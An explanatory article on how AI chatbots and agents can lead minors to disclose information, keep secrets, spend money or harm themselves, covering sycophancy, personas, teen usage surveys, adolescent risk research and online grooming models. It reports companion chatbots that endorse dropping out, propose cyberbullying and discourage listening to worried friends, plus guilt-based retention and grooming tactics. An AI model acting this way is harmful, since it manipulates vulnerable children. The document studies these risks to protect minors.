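# AI systems manipulating minors into carrying out tasks on their behalf

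## What it means for an AI system to get a minor to do something

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most teenagers in the United States now use one, mainly for information, schoolwork and fun, and many also talk to chatbots about their health, friends or moods. Some conversations end with the young person revealing something private, spending money, staying away from school or hurting somebody. Public concern about such acts rose after several deaths. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide after interacting with Character.AI, a service on which users talk with fictional characters. American state legislators introduced almost 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July.

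An *induced task* is an act that a young person carries out because a chatbot requested, urged or steered them toward it. If a boy tells a chatbot that he plans to skip school and it approves, skipping school is an induced task if he would have gone without the conversation, but not if he had already made up his mind. Outsiders can seldom tell which was the case, and the evidence available to them varies in strength. In a simulated-minor test, adult researchers or their software pose as a child and record the replies, which establishes what the chatbot urged but not whether a real child would have obeyed. A survey collects young people's own accounts, and a complaint filed in court gives one side's version of a single case.

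### From disclosure to self-harm

Disclosing personal information is the mildest task a chatbot can get a minor to do. For example, a girl gives a chatbot her real name and the name of her school because it asked about her day and then where she spends it. Keeping secrets is nearly as mild, as when a boy stops telling his parents about an online friendship after a chatbot tells him they would not understand. Spending can be as small as a 12-year-old buying new clothes for a chatbot's cartoon figure. Rule-breaking can be as ordinary as a pupil walking out of school in the middle of the day because a chatbot encouraged it.

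Serious cases have the same structure. A teenager carries a parcel across town for someone he has never met (crime), hits a classmate after an AI system spent the evening agreeing that the classmate deserved it (violence), or injures herself after a conversation in which the system treated the idea as reasonable (self-harm). Small tasks can also make larger ones easier to bring about. Secrecy in particular means that an adult who might have stopped the other tasks doesn't know about them.

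### How a chatbot produces a reply

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers have trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far as a single text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This choice usually involves chance, so the same message can produce different replies. JCOTS points out that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer.

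A model trained only to predict text converses poorly, so developers train it further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. Because people often like agreement, this training tends to produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with and please the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. If a teenager writes in a rage that she is finished with school, the sycophantic reply is to support her. The effects may outlast the chat. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from a chatbot made later interactions with other humans feel like more effort.

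A *persona* is the character a chatbot presents. The company usually sets it with written instructions, hidden from the user, at the start of the text the model continues. On character services, users can write their own personas. A persona can also shift over a long conversation without anyone intending it. If a jealous boyfriend has been speaking in the text so far, the model will most likely continue in that character.

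Most of what users experience as a chatbot's *memory* comes from the surrounding software, which saves facts about the user, or old messages, and inserts them into the text of new conversations. A fear confided in March can therefore shape a reply in June. Persona and memory together can turn almost any chatbot into a *companion chatbot*, one that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whatever its maker intended. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of expert consultations, notes that a general chatbot can become a companion in private, and argues for judging models by their behavior rather than by product type.

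An *AI agent* is the same kind of model combined with software that lets it act. A person gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a means of payment. The model writes an instruction to use one of the tools, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes the next instruction. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, ends the attempt or hits a set limit. An agent with an email account can write to people who never chose to talk to it, whereas an ordinary chatbot can affect the world only through the person typing to it.

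### Whose purpose the act serves

A model can influence a minor without any intention behind it. It can urge a girl to leave home because that reply fits the story so far and because raters once rewarded agreement. It is therefore more useful to sort cases by whose purpose the act serves than by what the chatbot "wanted". Whose purpose it serves affects who is to blame, where an investigator should look and what would stop it happening again.

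Sometimes getting a minor to do something serves no one's purpose outside the fiction of the AI's persona. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, found companion chatbots that readily supported ignoring parents and dropping out of school. One enthusiastically proposed cyberbullying to a tester who asked about revenge. When testers mentioned that friends were worried about them, companions discouraged them from listening. Such cases involve no accomplice or payment to trace, so the conversation may be the only evidence. Fixing the problem falls to whoever trains the model and writes the persona.

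An act can also serve the company's commercial interest. JCOTS lists harms that include purchases against the user's own interest and the disclosure of sensitive information, and links them to replies that induce guilt when a user tries to leave, daily login streaks, and digital items to unlock. Developers may have intended the effect, or may only have kept whichever version of the product held users longest. JCOTS says explicitly that such features can do harm even when developers don't intend it. One child's chat log is weak evidence of this pattern, because a single plea to stay looks like part of the character. The pattern shows up across thousands of users, in the company's design records and experiments, and changing it is a matter for product rules and consumer law.

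When an AI agent gets a minor to do something, its purpose is to meet a goal someone has given it. Suppose a business tells an agent to find out which local shops stock a product. The agent cannot walk into a shop, so it messages people nearby and offers a small payment for a photograph of the shelf. One of the people who answer is 13. The business owner intended the survey but never thought about children. An investigator would want the agent's record of messages and payments. The obvious remedy is to limit whom an agent may ask and what it may ask them to do.

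The remaining possibility is that a human offender uses AI, for instance to write like a teenager or to keep up many conversations at once. The offender then has ordinary criminal intent, and can be detected through accounts, money and repeated contact with different children, just as if they had typed every word themselves. Shutting down the chatbot would leave the offender free to use another one, so the police need to act as well as the platform.

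Real cases will mix these four. A persona that pleads with a boy to keep talking at two in the morning stays in character and also raises the company's usage figures. All four can look the same to the boy, who sees a friendly chat partner that remembers him and asks for something.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

An AI system can influence a minor in several ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion* does this openly, with relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener is free to weigh and reject. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *Deception* is manipulation that plants a false belief. *Coercion*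 is separate from all of these because it forcibly narrows the person's choices.

A chatbot could get a 13-year-old to pay the same amount for a subscription in several ways. Telling her the price and what the free version lacks is rational persuasion. If its persona expresses grief at the thought of losing her, that is manipulation. Falsely claiming that the price will double at midnight is deception, and threatening to show her private messages to her classmates unless she pays is coercion.

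Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's reasoning, and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. Under a strict reading, a system without intentions could do neither, so a child whom a persona had shamed into secrecy would not have been manipulated. Their measurements avoid this problem by counting manipulative cues in the model's output, which requires no judgment about intent. For chatbots, it is sounder to define manipulation by how it works, as influence that bypasses or weakens reasoning. This broader definition does not distinguish an accident of training from a scheme, so blame has to be assessed separately for the people who built, deployed or misused the system.

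Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes *process harm*, even when the attempt fails, because it doesn't respect the person's own deliberation. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or act goes against the person's interests. If a persona begs a girl to stay and she feels guilty but logs off anyway, she has suffered only process harm. Testers can look for process harm before a product is released because it is visible in what the model writes. Parents and courts usually encounter outcome harm first.

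That scheme gives little attention to the reverse combination, a bad outcome from an honest process, and the researchers expressly leave aside the circumstances in which rational persuasion might do harm. That question is hard to set aside with minors. Rational persuasion is benign because the listener can scrutinise the reasons, and adolescents are still developing that ability. A truthful answer, given without pressure, can still lead a 12-year-old to do something dangerous, so an AI system can induce a task without manipulation.

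### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Surveys show how many young people have conversations in which an AI system could get them to do something. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because their main questions are about AI use and conversation topics, not what the young person did next.

The newest American figures come from interviews with 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 65% had used AI in their free time, and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly. Use starts well before 13, the minimum age on the most popular services. 36% of nine-year-olds had tried a chatbot or companion, as had 73% of 13-year-olds.

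Other national surveys report similar figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 people in March, put chatbot use at 67% of those aged 9 to 17 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, found 64% among 13- to 17-year-olds. Thorn, a child-protection group, also found 67% among minors in *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026), and Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British figure of 64% for ages 9 to 17. The JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, found a much higher figure of 90%, reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) explains that JED's 5,560 respondents attended 21 schools that were all enrolled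 in its programmes, so the sample is not nationally representative.

Surveys differ on what young people use chatbots for. In the Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used them to find information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media reports that 37% of children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children surveyed. JED's figure for turning to AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed is 57%.

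Differences in wording explain much of the spread between the surveys' results. NPR quotes a 15-year-old who was so frightened of a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be all right. He clearly belongs in JED's 57%, but it is unclear whether he would tell Pew that he had sought "emotional support". Most children still prefer to take personal problems to people. Only 5% of Common Sense Media's respondents said they would go to a chatbot first, though the share was 14% among those who often felt lonely.

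Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots vary far more widely, from 9% to 79%. The 9%, which JCOTS takes from Pew, is the share of American teenagers who use Character.AI, a product sold for social purposes. JED's 12% is the share of students who use AI for friendship or companionship, whatever the product. Toward the high end, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported 72% for ages 13 to 17. That survey asked about chatbots designed for personal conversation and excluded plain homework helpers, but BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok's companions* notes that its definition could include ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them for personal talk.

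The 79% figure comes from Britain, where researchers at Bangor University screened 1,279 teenagers aged 13 to 18 and found only 270 who had not used an AI companion. One of the researchers writes in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality a Phrase Defining the Next Year of AI Regulation* that 78% of users named ChatGPT, and that a policy aimed at a special class of companion products would miss most of the actual use. JCOTS reaches the same view by tracing the risks to the underlying models and their design features. Both are probably right about policy, but the high figures are likely to overstate attachment, because someone who once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel may count the same as someone who talks to a persona every night.

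Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) found that 52% of the users surveyed, or roughly 41% of all the teenagers screened, had confided something important or serious to an AI companion at least once. About 53% of users placed moderate to complete trust in the information and advice they received. Most did not believe that an AI companion can feel, but 56% believed that it can think or understand.

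## How adolescents weigh risks and respond to requests

Whether a teenager acts on a chatbot's suggestion depends partly on how teenagers make decisions in general. Most of the relevant research set out to explain reckless driving, drug use and crime. It started from the finding that teenagers take more risks than adults in daily life but often do not in laboratory tests. Albert, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making*, think the setting explains the difference. Laboratory participants sit alone in a quiet room, whereas teenagers tend to take real risks with other teenagers.

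### The dual systems model

Albert and colleagues attribute adolescent risk-taking to a mismatch between two brain systems that mature at different speeds, an account psychologists call the *dual systems model*. The reward system makes people want things. It includes the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The control system holds back impulses and lets people compare options with some care. It includes the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

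Around puberty, the reward system quickly becomes more responsive to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in anticipating rewards, and to social signals such as faces and approval. Self-control develops much more slowly and keeps improving into the twenties. For several years, then, teenagers are strongly drawn to rewards while their ability to resist them is still growing. According to the model, friends make this mismatch worse because their company is rewarding in itself and makes other immediate rewards more appealing.

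An experiment with adults illustrates how a pleasant social signal can influence an unrelated choice. Researchers showed people happy or angry faces, disguised so that nobody consciously noticed them, and then offered them an unfamiliar drink. Those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more, although the two groups reported the same mood. Albert and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger in a teenager surrounded by friends.

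Teenagers can reason about risks, but they may not act on that reasoning under social pressure. A 15-year-old may explain well why she should not lend her bank card to someone she has just met, and then lend it that evening because the person is charming and refusing would be awkward.

### Calm and emotional decisions

Psychologists call a decision "cold" when a person makes it calmly, and "hot" when emotion, time pressure or other people influence it. If the dual systems model is right, teenagers should match adults at cold decisions before they match them at hot ones. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019) tested this on 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, India, Kenya, Sweden and the United States.

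Each participant spent two hours on a set of tests. Some measured *cognitive capacity*, such as how many digits a person could repeat backwards or how many words they could produce in a minute. Others measured *psychosocial maturity*, which here mostly means self-restraint. For these, participants rated their own ability to resist their friends' influence, chose between a small reward now and a larger one later, and played a card game in which they had to learn to avoid the losing decks. They also solved a puzzle while researchers timed how long they paused before the first move.

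Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and then changed little. Psychosocial maturity rose steadily across the whole age range, with no distinct change at 18. But in the United States it levelled off in the twenties, and in Jordan and Kenya it was not significantly related to age. Across the full sample, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so some 14-year-olds must have scored above many adults. The researchers tested different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up, which makes it harder to separate development from differences between generations.

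Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal age boundaries instead of one. The lower, perhaps at 16, would apply to decisions people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercive influence. The higher, at 18 or above, would apply to situations in which immaturity may distort judgment. A conversation with a chatbot can move from the first kind of situation to the second, as when it begins with a question about train times and an hour later has become a tearful discussion of leaving home.

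### Driving games with friends watching

The best-known evidence about hot decisions comes from simple driving games. *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005) tested 306 people in three age groups: 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or older. Players had to drive a car as far as they could, knowing that a wall might appear without warning. The researchers randomly assigned them to play alone or with two people of their own age in the room.

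Players of all ages took about the same amount of risk when alone. When they played in groups, the youngest age group scored twice as high on an index of risky driving, the middle age group scored about 50% higher, and the adults' scores did not change. In Gardner and Steinberg's questionnaires, people in groups also paid more attention to the benefits of risky behaviour, relative to its drawbacks, than people on their own.

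Friends in the same room can egg each other on, so a later experiment limited what they could say. Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking by Enhancing Activity in the Brain's Reward Circuitry*, scanned the brains of 40 people as they played a driving game: 14 adolescents aged 14 to 18, 14 young adults and 12 adults in their mid to late twenties. Each brought two friends. The player drove through 20 intersections where the light turned yellow. Braking caused a short delay, and driving on caused none if the road was clear, but a crash caused a longer delay than braking. The researchers paid players for finishing quickly. In half the rounds, the friends watched on a monitor in the next room. They spoke to the player over an intercom between rounds and were told not to influence the player's choices either way.

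Only the adolescents ran significantly more yellow lights when their friends were watching, and they crashed more often as a result. Brain scans showed that the adolescents' ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex became more active with an audience, while the older groups' did not. The adolescents' control regions were less active than the adults', but having an audience did not change that activity. Friends seem to have made the risk more attractive without weakening the adolescents' self-control. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (Mercurio, García-López and colleagues, 2020) describes a gambling experiment with 28 adolescents aged 15 to 17 that produced much the same pattern.

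Accident records show a similar pattern. *The developing adolescent brain* (Blakemore, 2026) cites American data in which one passenger raises the risk of a fatal crash by 44% for drivers under 21, and three or more quadruple it. Passengers might raise the risk by distracting the driver, but distraction does not easily explain why 14-year-olds in one driving experiment took *fewer* risks with their mother present than alone.

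A silent audience also has a weak influence. In *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, another simulated driving experiment, adolescents had many more crashes when their passengers both liked risk and told them what to do. A chatbot is more like these passengers than like a friend watching on a monitor, because it answers every message and often offers advice.

### Watchers who are out of sight

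Two experiments that Albert and colleagues review suggest that a companion need not be physically present to affect adolescents' choices. This matters for chatbots, which have no physical presence. Researchers led older adolescents to believe, falsely, that an unseen, anonymous person their own age was watching them from an adjoining room. The participants showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. They also gambled more, but only if they had described themselves as relatively easy for friends to influence.

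Even the prospect of being compared with peers later may be enough to increase risk-taking. Vorobyev, Kwon and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in a Computerized Driving Task*, recruited 34 male students aged 18 and 19 from a Finnish vocational school. After two rounds of the yellow-light game, the researchers said they would present the next results at school and reveal who had been fastest. The more cautious half then ran an average of 5.4 lights out of 19, up from 4.1, and the bolder half ran 11.4, up from 10.5. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the competitive rounds always came last, so practice or boredom could have contributed, and because anyone in a race has a reason to hurry.

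Blakemore describes research that used an experimental chat room, the experimental setting closest to a chatbot. Young adolescents saw popular peers express willingness to volunteer and help others. Their own intentions to help increased, and the increase partly persisted when they answered again in private. The influence here was benign, but its persistence matters for tasks induced by an AI, since a teenager usually carries them out after the conversation has ended.

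### Giving in to authority

Many users treat a chatbot more as a knowledgeable adult than as a friend, but how much this makes them heed its advice may depend on their age. In experiments that Blakemore reviews, people rated how risky various situations were, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. Most age groups were influenced more by adults' ratings than by teenagers', but 12- to 14-year-olds were influenced more by other teenagers, and 15- to 18-year-olds were influenced equally by both. A chatbot persona that presents itself as a teenager might therefore affect a 13-year-old's judgment of risk more than one that sounds like a doctor, although these experiments did not test advice from a machine.

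Redlich and Goodman (2003), in *Taking responsibility for an act not committed*, directly studied compliance with a demand, which is different from judging a risk. They falsely led participants to believe that they had crashed a computer, then asked them to sign a statement taking responsibility. They compared young adults with two groups of minors, one aged 12 or 13 and the other 15 or 16, and showed false evidence of guilt to half the people in each group.

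Younger participants were more likely to take the blame, and so were those who scored high on a test of suggestibility. In the youngest group, 78% complied. *Testimony and Interrogation*, a 2006 review in *American Psychologist*, reports that the false evidence had a significantly stronger effect on both groups of minors than on the adults. However, age made no significant difference to whether participants came to *believe* that they had crashed the computer.

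A teenager may also do what a chatbot persona asks because refusing is uncomfortable, while privately doubting that it is a good idea. Surveys of whether teenagers trust a chatbot's advice, such as Bangor University's, would not measure this kind of compliance.

The review links such compliance to conditions that police interrogators deliberately create. Interrogators separate the suspect from familiar people, present confession as the way out, and offer excuses that make the crime seem less serious. Adolescents give more weight than adults to immediate relief, and many who confess falsely later say they thought they could then go home. Allen Chesnet, a 16-year-old with learning disabilities, falsely confessed to a murder for this reason and spent six months in an adult jail. Fatigue also makes people more suggestible. In one collection of proven false confessions, the interrogations lasted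 16.3 hours on average, whereas ordinary interrogations usually take less than two hours.

Signing to accept blame for a broken computer has minor consequences, so the laboratory figures cannot be used to estimate how many teenagers would accept blame for a crime. Interrogation also differs from chatbot use because a suspect cannot leave the room, while a user can close the app. The parts of interrogation that apply better to chatbots are isolation from people who might object, tiredness, and excuses that make an act seem less serious than it is.

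### Objections to the model and the experiments

Brain-imaging studies of adolescents are often very small. Chein and colleagues tested only 14 adolescents, and their results are less conclusive than the usual summary suggests. The increase in risky driving when friends were present was statistically significant among adolescents but not among adults, which does not by itself show that friends affect adolescents more. Showing that requires comparing the size of the effect between the two groups, and the difference fell short of significance (p = 0.084, against the customary threshold of 0.05). Gardner and Steinberg's driving results come from a much larger sample tested without a scanner, so the behavioural claim is better supported than the explanation in terms of brain regions.

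The effect of peers on adolescents' risk-taking also varies. *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers* (Venticinque, McMillan and Guyer, 2024) cites an experiment in which adolescents further through puberty took fewer risks with peers present than when alone. The dual systems model ties sensitivity to rewards to puberty, so its supporters would probably have predicted the opposite.

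Another worry is that decisions at a simulated yellow light may have little to do with drug use or theft. *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?* notes that only one earlier study, of older adolescents, had checked whether the yellow-light game predicts risk-taking outside the laboratory. The accident data partly address this worry for driving, but no comparable statistics link the presence of friends to secrecy, spending or self-harm.

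The model also implies that risk-taking peaks in the middle of adolescence. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, do not always find that adolescents take more risks than children, and the peak does not reliably appear within the teenage years. In *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers*, Lauriola, Cerniglia and colleagues (2022) gave 103 Italians aged 13 to 19 a card game in which each card they turned over earned points until a penalty card appeared. Age made no difference to how many cards they turned over.

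Supporters of the model can answer that children have fewer opportunities to take risks. A nine-year-old may be just as drawn to a risk as a 15-year-old but has no car, little money and a parent nearby. If that is correct, chatbots pose a risk to younger children too, because a private conversation removes some of the supervision that keeps them out of trouble. Many children start using chatbots well before their teens.

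Some of the strongest counter-evidence suggests that social influence can improve adolescents' self-control. Bouhours, Camarda and colleagues (2021), in *How does social evaluation influence Hot and Cool inhibitory control in adolescence?*, asked 12- to 14-year-olds and young adults to name the emotion on a face while ignoring a misleading word printed underneath. Some did this alone and others in front of an evaluator, who was a classmate in one experiment and an expert in the other. In both experiments, adolescents controlled their responses better with an evaluator present, while adults were unaffected. This counts against the idea that peers act only on the reward system, as Chein and colleagues' scans had suggested.

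Adults can cancel the effect of peers. In a project report for the US Army, Steinberg found that adding one slightly older adult to a group of young men reduced their risk-taking and their sensitivity to rewards. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, a review, mentions similar results with a mother and with an unfamiliar adult. Peers can also encourage good behaviour. In one experiment, young adolescents adjusted their charitable donations toward those of generous peers more than adults did.

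Blakemore uses these findings to offer a different explanation of why teenagers go along with friends. For a teenager, losing a place in the group is immediate and painful, while the legal or medical consequences of an act are distant and uncertain. Given those priorities, going along can be rational even when it looks like poor self-control. The two explanations are partly compatible, but they imply different remedies. A delay or a reminder of the risks should help if the main problem is poor self-control. If the teenager is protecting a relationship, it would help more to make refusing less of a threat to that relationship, for instance by ensuring that a persona never sulks or threatens to leave when a user says no.

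### Which young people are more susceptible

Age is the easiest difference to observe. Children of 12 and 13 have not yet reached adult levels of reasoning even when calm, and they were the most compliant group in Redlich and Goodman's experiment. A 17-year-old can generally reason like an adult when calm but may reason less well under emotional pressure. A safeguard that relies on explaining the risks clearly should therefore work best for older teenagers who are calm.

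Loneliness appears to change how adolescents respond to both rewards and dangers. In an experiment by Blakemore and colleagues, 16- to 19-year-olds twice spent three to four hours alone in a room with puzzles and refreshments, once with no contact with anyone and once with access to their phones. After complete isolation, they pursued rewards faster and judged hazardous situations less risky than on a normal day. They also reacted more strongly to signs of threat. Their susceptibility to peer influence did not change, so isolation seems to have altered their own view of the risk.

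Online contact with people reduced some of these effects, though not the heightened response to threats. Whether chatbots would do the same is an open question. It matters because lonely children are more willing than others to confide in them. A few hours of imposed solitude is also a poor model of a year of feeling friendless.

Teenagers with emotional and behavioural problems may take more risks even when they are calm. Lauriola and colleagues used two versions of their card game. Players in the hot version turned the cards one at a time and saw each result immediately, while those in the cold version decided in advance how many to turn. Emotional and behavioural problems correlated with greater risk-taking only in the cold version. The study had 103 participants from a single school and needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that a calm conversation is safe for a teenager with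 such problems. Conflict with peers may matter too, since Venticinque and colleagues cite research in which adolescents who reported more of it took more risks.

Little of this research covers neurodevelopmental conditions such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Vorobyev and colleagues' participants had no history of neurological or psychiatric problems, and Venticinque and colleagues concentrate on typical development. Chesnet's confession involved both a learning disability and severe pressure, but one case cannot establish how much the disability contributed. Teenagers with these conditions may be more susceptible to some kinds of request and less to others. For example, a teenager who cares little about what classmates think might resist an appeal to popularity but still follow a confident instruction exactly.

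Screening for susceptible individuals looks unpromising so far. Vorobyev and colleagues chose participants with extreme scores on personality questionnaires, which should have made any link easy to find. The scores predicted neither how many risks the young men took nor how much the competition affected them. On three of the questions, those who described themselves as more resistant to peers took more risks in the competitive rounds. A company that asked teenagers at sign-up whether others easily influence them would probably learn little from the answers.

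### From human company to a chatbot

Teenagers decide as well as adults in a testing room, and an unhurried, private conversation has much in common with that setting. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about the dangers of a drug can take time over the answer, without classmates looking on. Some teenagers may well reason better with a chatbot than in a group. This does not apply to a 12-year-old, whose reasoning is still developing, and the advantage lasts only while the conversation stays calm.

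When a persona pleads, flatters or takes offence, the decision becomes emotionally charged, or "hot". The experiments with unseen observers suggest that this can happen without anyone else in the room. Privacy then becomes a disadvantage, because it excludes the parent or other adult whose presence made adolescents more cautious. Steinberg's report for the US Army found that the presence of peers affected young adults' decisions about as much as mental fatigue did, and a teenager talking to a companion at two in the morning may be influenced by both the companion and fatigue.

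However, the influencers in these experiments were all human, or the participants believed they were. A teenager may value a friend's approval because the friend could have withheld it, so approval from a sycophantic chatbot, which approves of nearly everything, may matter less. Unlike a friend, a chatbot also cannot spread a story at school or drop someone from the group, which should make it easier to refuse but also easier to confide in. It is unknown whether teenagers who believe a chatbot can think or feel find its requests harder to refuse. Experiments in which children go along with robots' wrong answers are relevant, but they test judgment more than risk-taking.

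The experiments also exposed participants to peer influence for only minutes or hours, and measured their behavior in a game shortly afterwards. A companion chatbot can talk to the same child every night for months, remember what worked, and make requests unrelated to the choices in a driving game. Researchers could begin to test how much of the peer effect carries over to chatbots by running the same driving game with identical messages, telling some teenagers that a classmate had written them and others that a program had.

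## How offenders bring minors to act for them

People who exploit children can spend months on one child. They may want the child to send a sexual photograph, deliver a parcel or shoot someone. *Grooming* means building a minor's trust and dependence in order to exploit them, sexually or for crime. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* points out that grooming takes longer than *solicitation*, an unwanted sexual question or request that can happen once and with hardly any earlier contact. Academic models of grooming mostly concern sexual abuse. The main sources on recruitment into crime are police forces, prosecutors and crime-prevention agencies, which know only about the cases that reach them.

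### Models of online sexual grooming

Rachel O'Connell, a researcher on internet safety, published a widely used six-stage model of online grooming in 2003. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. The adult first makes friends with the child and checks through photographs or video calls that she is who she claims to be. He then talks with her about her family, school and interests. In the third stage, *risk assessment*, he finds out whether she is isolated and whether anyone monitors her messages, and asks for secrecy. In the fourth, *exclusivity*, he presents the relationship as special and she comes to depend on it. In the fifth he gradually introduces sexual talk, and in the sixth he proposes to meet.

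Parents could notice something wrong well before the fifth stage. An online friend who asks when the adults will be out, or asks a child to keep the friendship secret, is a warning sign even if every message is polite. Whether the person seems sinister is a poor guide, because in research cited by Zhang and colleagues, most teenagers who received unwanted sexual approaches got them from people who seemed harmless or whom they already knew.

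*Luring communication theory*, which Loreen Olson and colleagues proposed in 2007, centres on false trust. The offender gains access to a child, then builds trust, makes sexual subjects seem normal and isolates the child. Each of these makes the others easier. He then attempts abuse. Isolation can be physical or emotional. A girl who is at home with her family every evening may still be isolated if she believes that only one person online understands her. A parent might notice that she has begun to repeat someone else's complaints about her friends.

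In 2016, Nuria Lorenzo-Dus, Cristina Izura and Rocío Pérez-Tattam, who study language, published a model that gives more attention to how an offender finds out what a child will agree to, which they call *compliance testing*. The offender may make a small request, or pretend to back away so that the child asks to continue. In their model, compliance testing happens alongside trust-building, isolation and sexual talk rather than in sequence. The warning sign is a contact who keeps asking a child to prove something, such as her maturity or her trust in him. An adult who sees only one of these requests may think it trivial.

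The model of Georgia Winters, Elizabeth Jeglic and Leah Kaylor (2020) begins earlier, with the selection of a victim, such as a child who is lonely or has little supervision. After access, trust and desensitisation, it adds a final stage in which the offender keeps the child silent and available after the abuse. The offender may do this by showing affection, making the child feel responsible or making threats. At this point, a child may seem equally frightened of losing contact with someone and of hearing from them.

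### The evidence behind the models

Very little of the evidence in these studies shows an offender talking to an actual child. O'Connell spent five years as a participant observer in chat rooms, posing as a child. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues analysed 24 chat logs from Perverted-Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as minors online to expose men who approached them. Olson's group used published research, mostly on offline abuse, and Winters and colleagues used the literature and expert judgment.

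Decoy chats give a distorted picture of grooming. A volunteer who wants a conviction stays in conversations that many children would leave, never tells a parent, and has a strong reason to let the offender arrange a meeting. Models based on these chats will therefore make grooming look smoother than it is and more directed at meeting in person. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* notes that grooming need not lead to a meeting, and that talking about one may itself serve as fantasy. Decoy chats also can't show how offenders keep control after abuse. The Perverted-Justice chats are also old, dating from 2003 to 2016.

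Police logs of real cases involve actual children rather than decoys, but they include only offences that somebody reported or discovered. Interviews with victims rely on memory and exclude the many children who tell no one. Thorn found that 9- to 12-year-olds have become about as likely as older teenagers to keep a harmful online experience to themselves.

Offenders' own accounts suggest that grooming may also involve less planning than the models describe. Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, interviewed 14 men who had groomed children online and proposed three routes into it: a search for social connection, addictive behaviour, and fantasy or roleplay. Only some of these begin with a man choosing a victim. These men have reasons to say they drifted into grooming, so the interviews are better evidence that several routes exist than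 of how common each one is.

Researchers agree more on the order of the stages. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* describes O'Connell's stages as a typical sequence that offenders don't always follow. In 2015, Pamela Black and colleagues examined chats by 44 convicted offenders and found most of the expected tactics, but at different points in the conversation than the model predicts. One analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite found that relationship-forming was the dominant stage in offenders' messages, so someone checking a chat for sexual words could miss a great deal of grooming.

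Estimates of how long grooming takes range from minutes to years. Zhang and colleagues say the whole process takes from a few days to several years. Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic studied 100 decoy transcripts in 2017 and found that most of the men raised sex early. The WeProtect Global Alliance, an international child-protection body, reported in 2023 that conversations on gaming platforms became high-risk after 45 minutes on average, and in one case after 19 seconds. Those figures came from a content-moderation company and measure when a chat turned dangerous, which may be long before a child does anything the offender asks. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, a review of research, suggests that constant access and anonymity may speed grooming up. This is plausible, but a fair test would need comparable records of offline grooming, and few in-person conversations are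 recorded.

### Contract violence by teenagers

In March 2025 a 16-year-old in Stockholm shot and killed Rio, also 16, who was leaving the gym with friends. According to court documents described in ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026), the gunman had a debt to pay off, and a teenager he knew offered to add him to encrypted chat groups that offered money for committing crimes. The gunman shot the wrong person, and police found him minutes away, waiting for a taxi that others had ordered for him. A court sentenced him to nine and a half years in prison.

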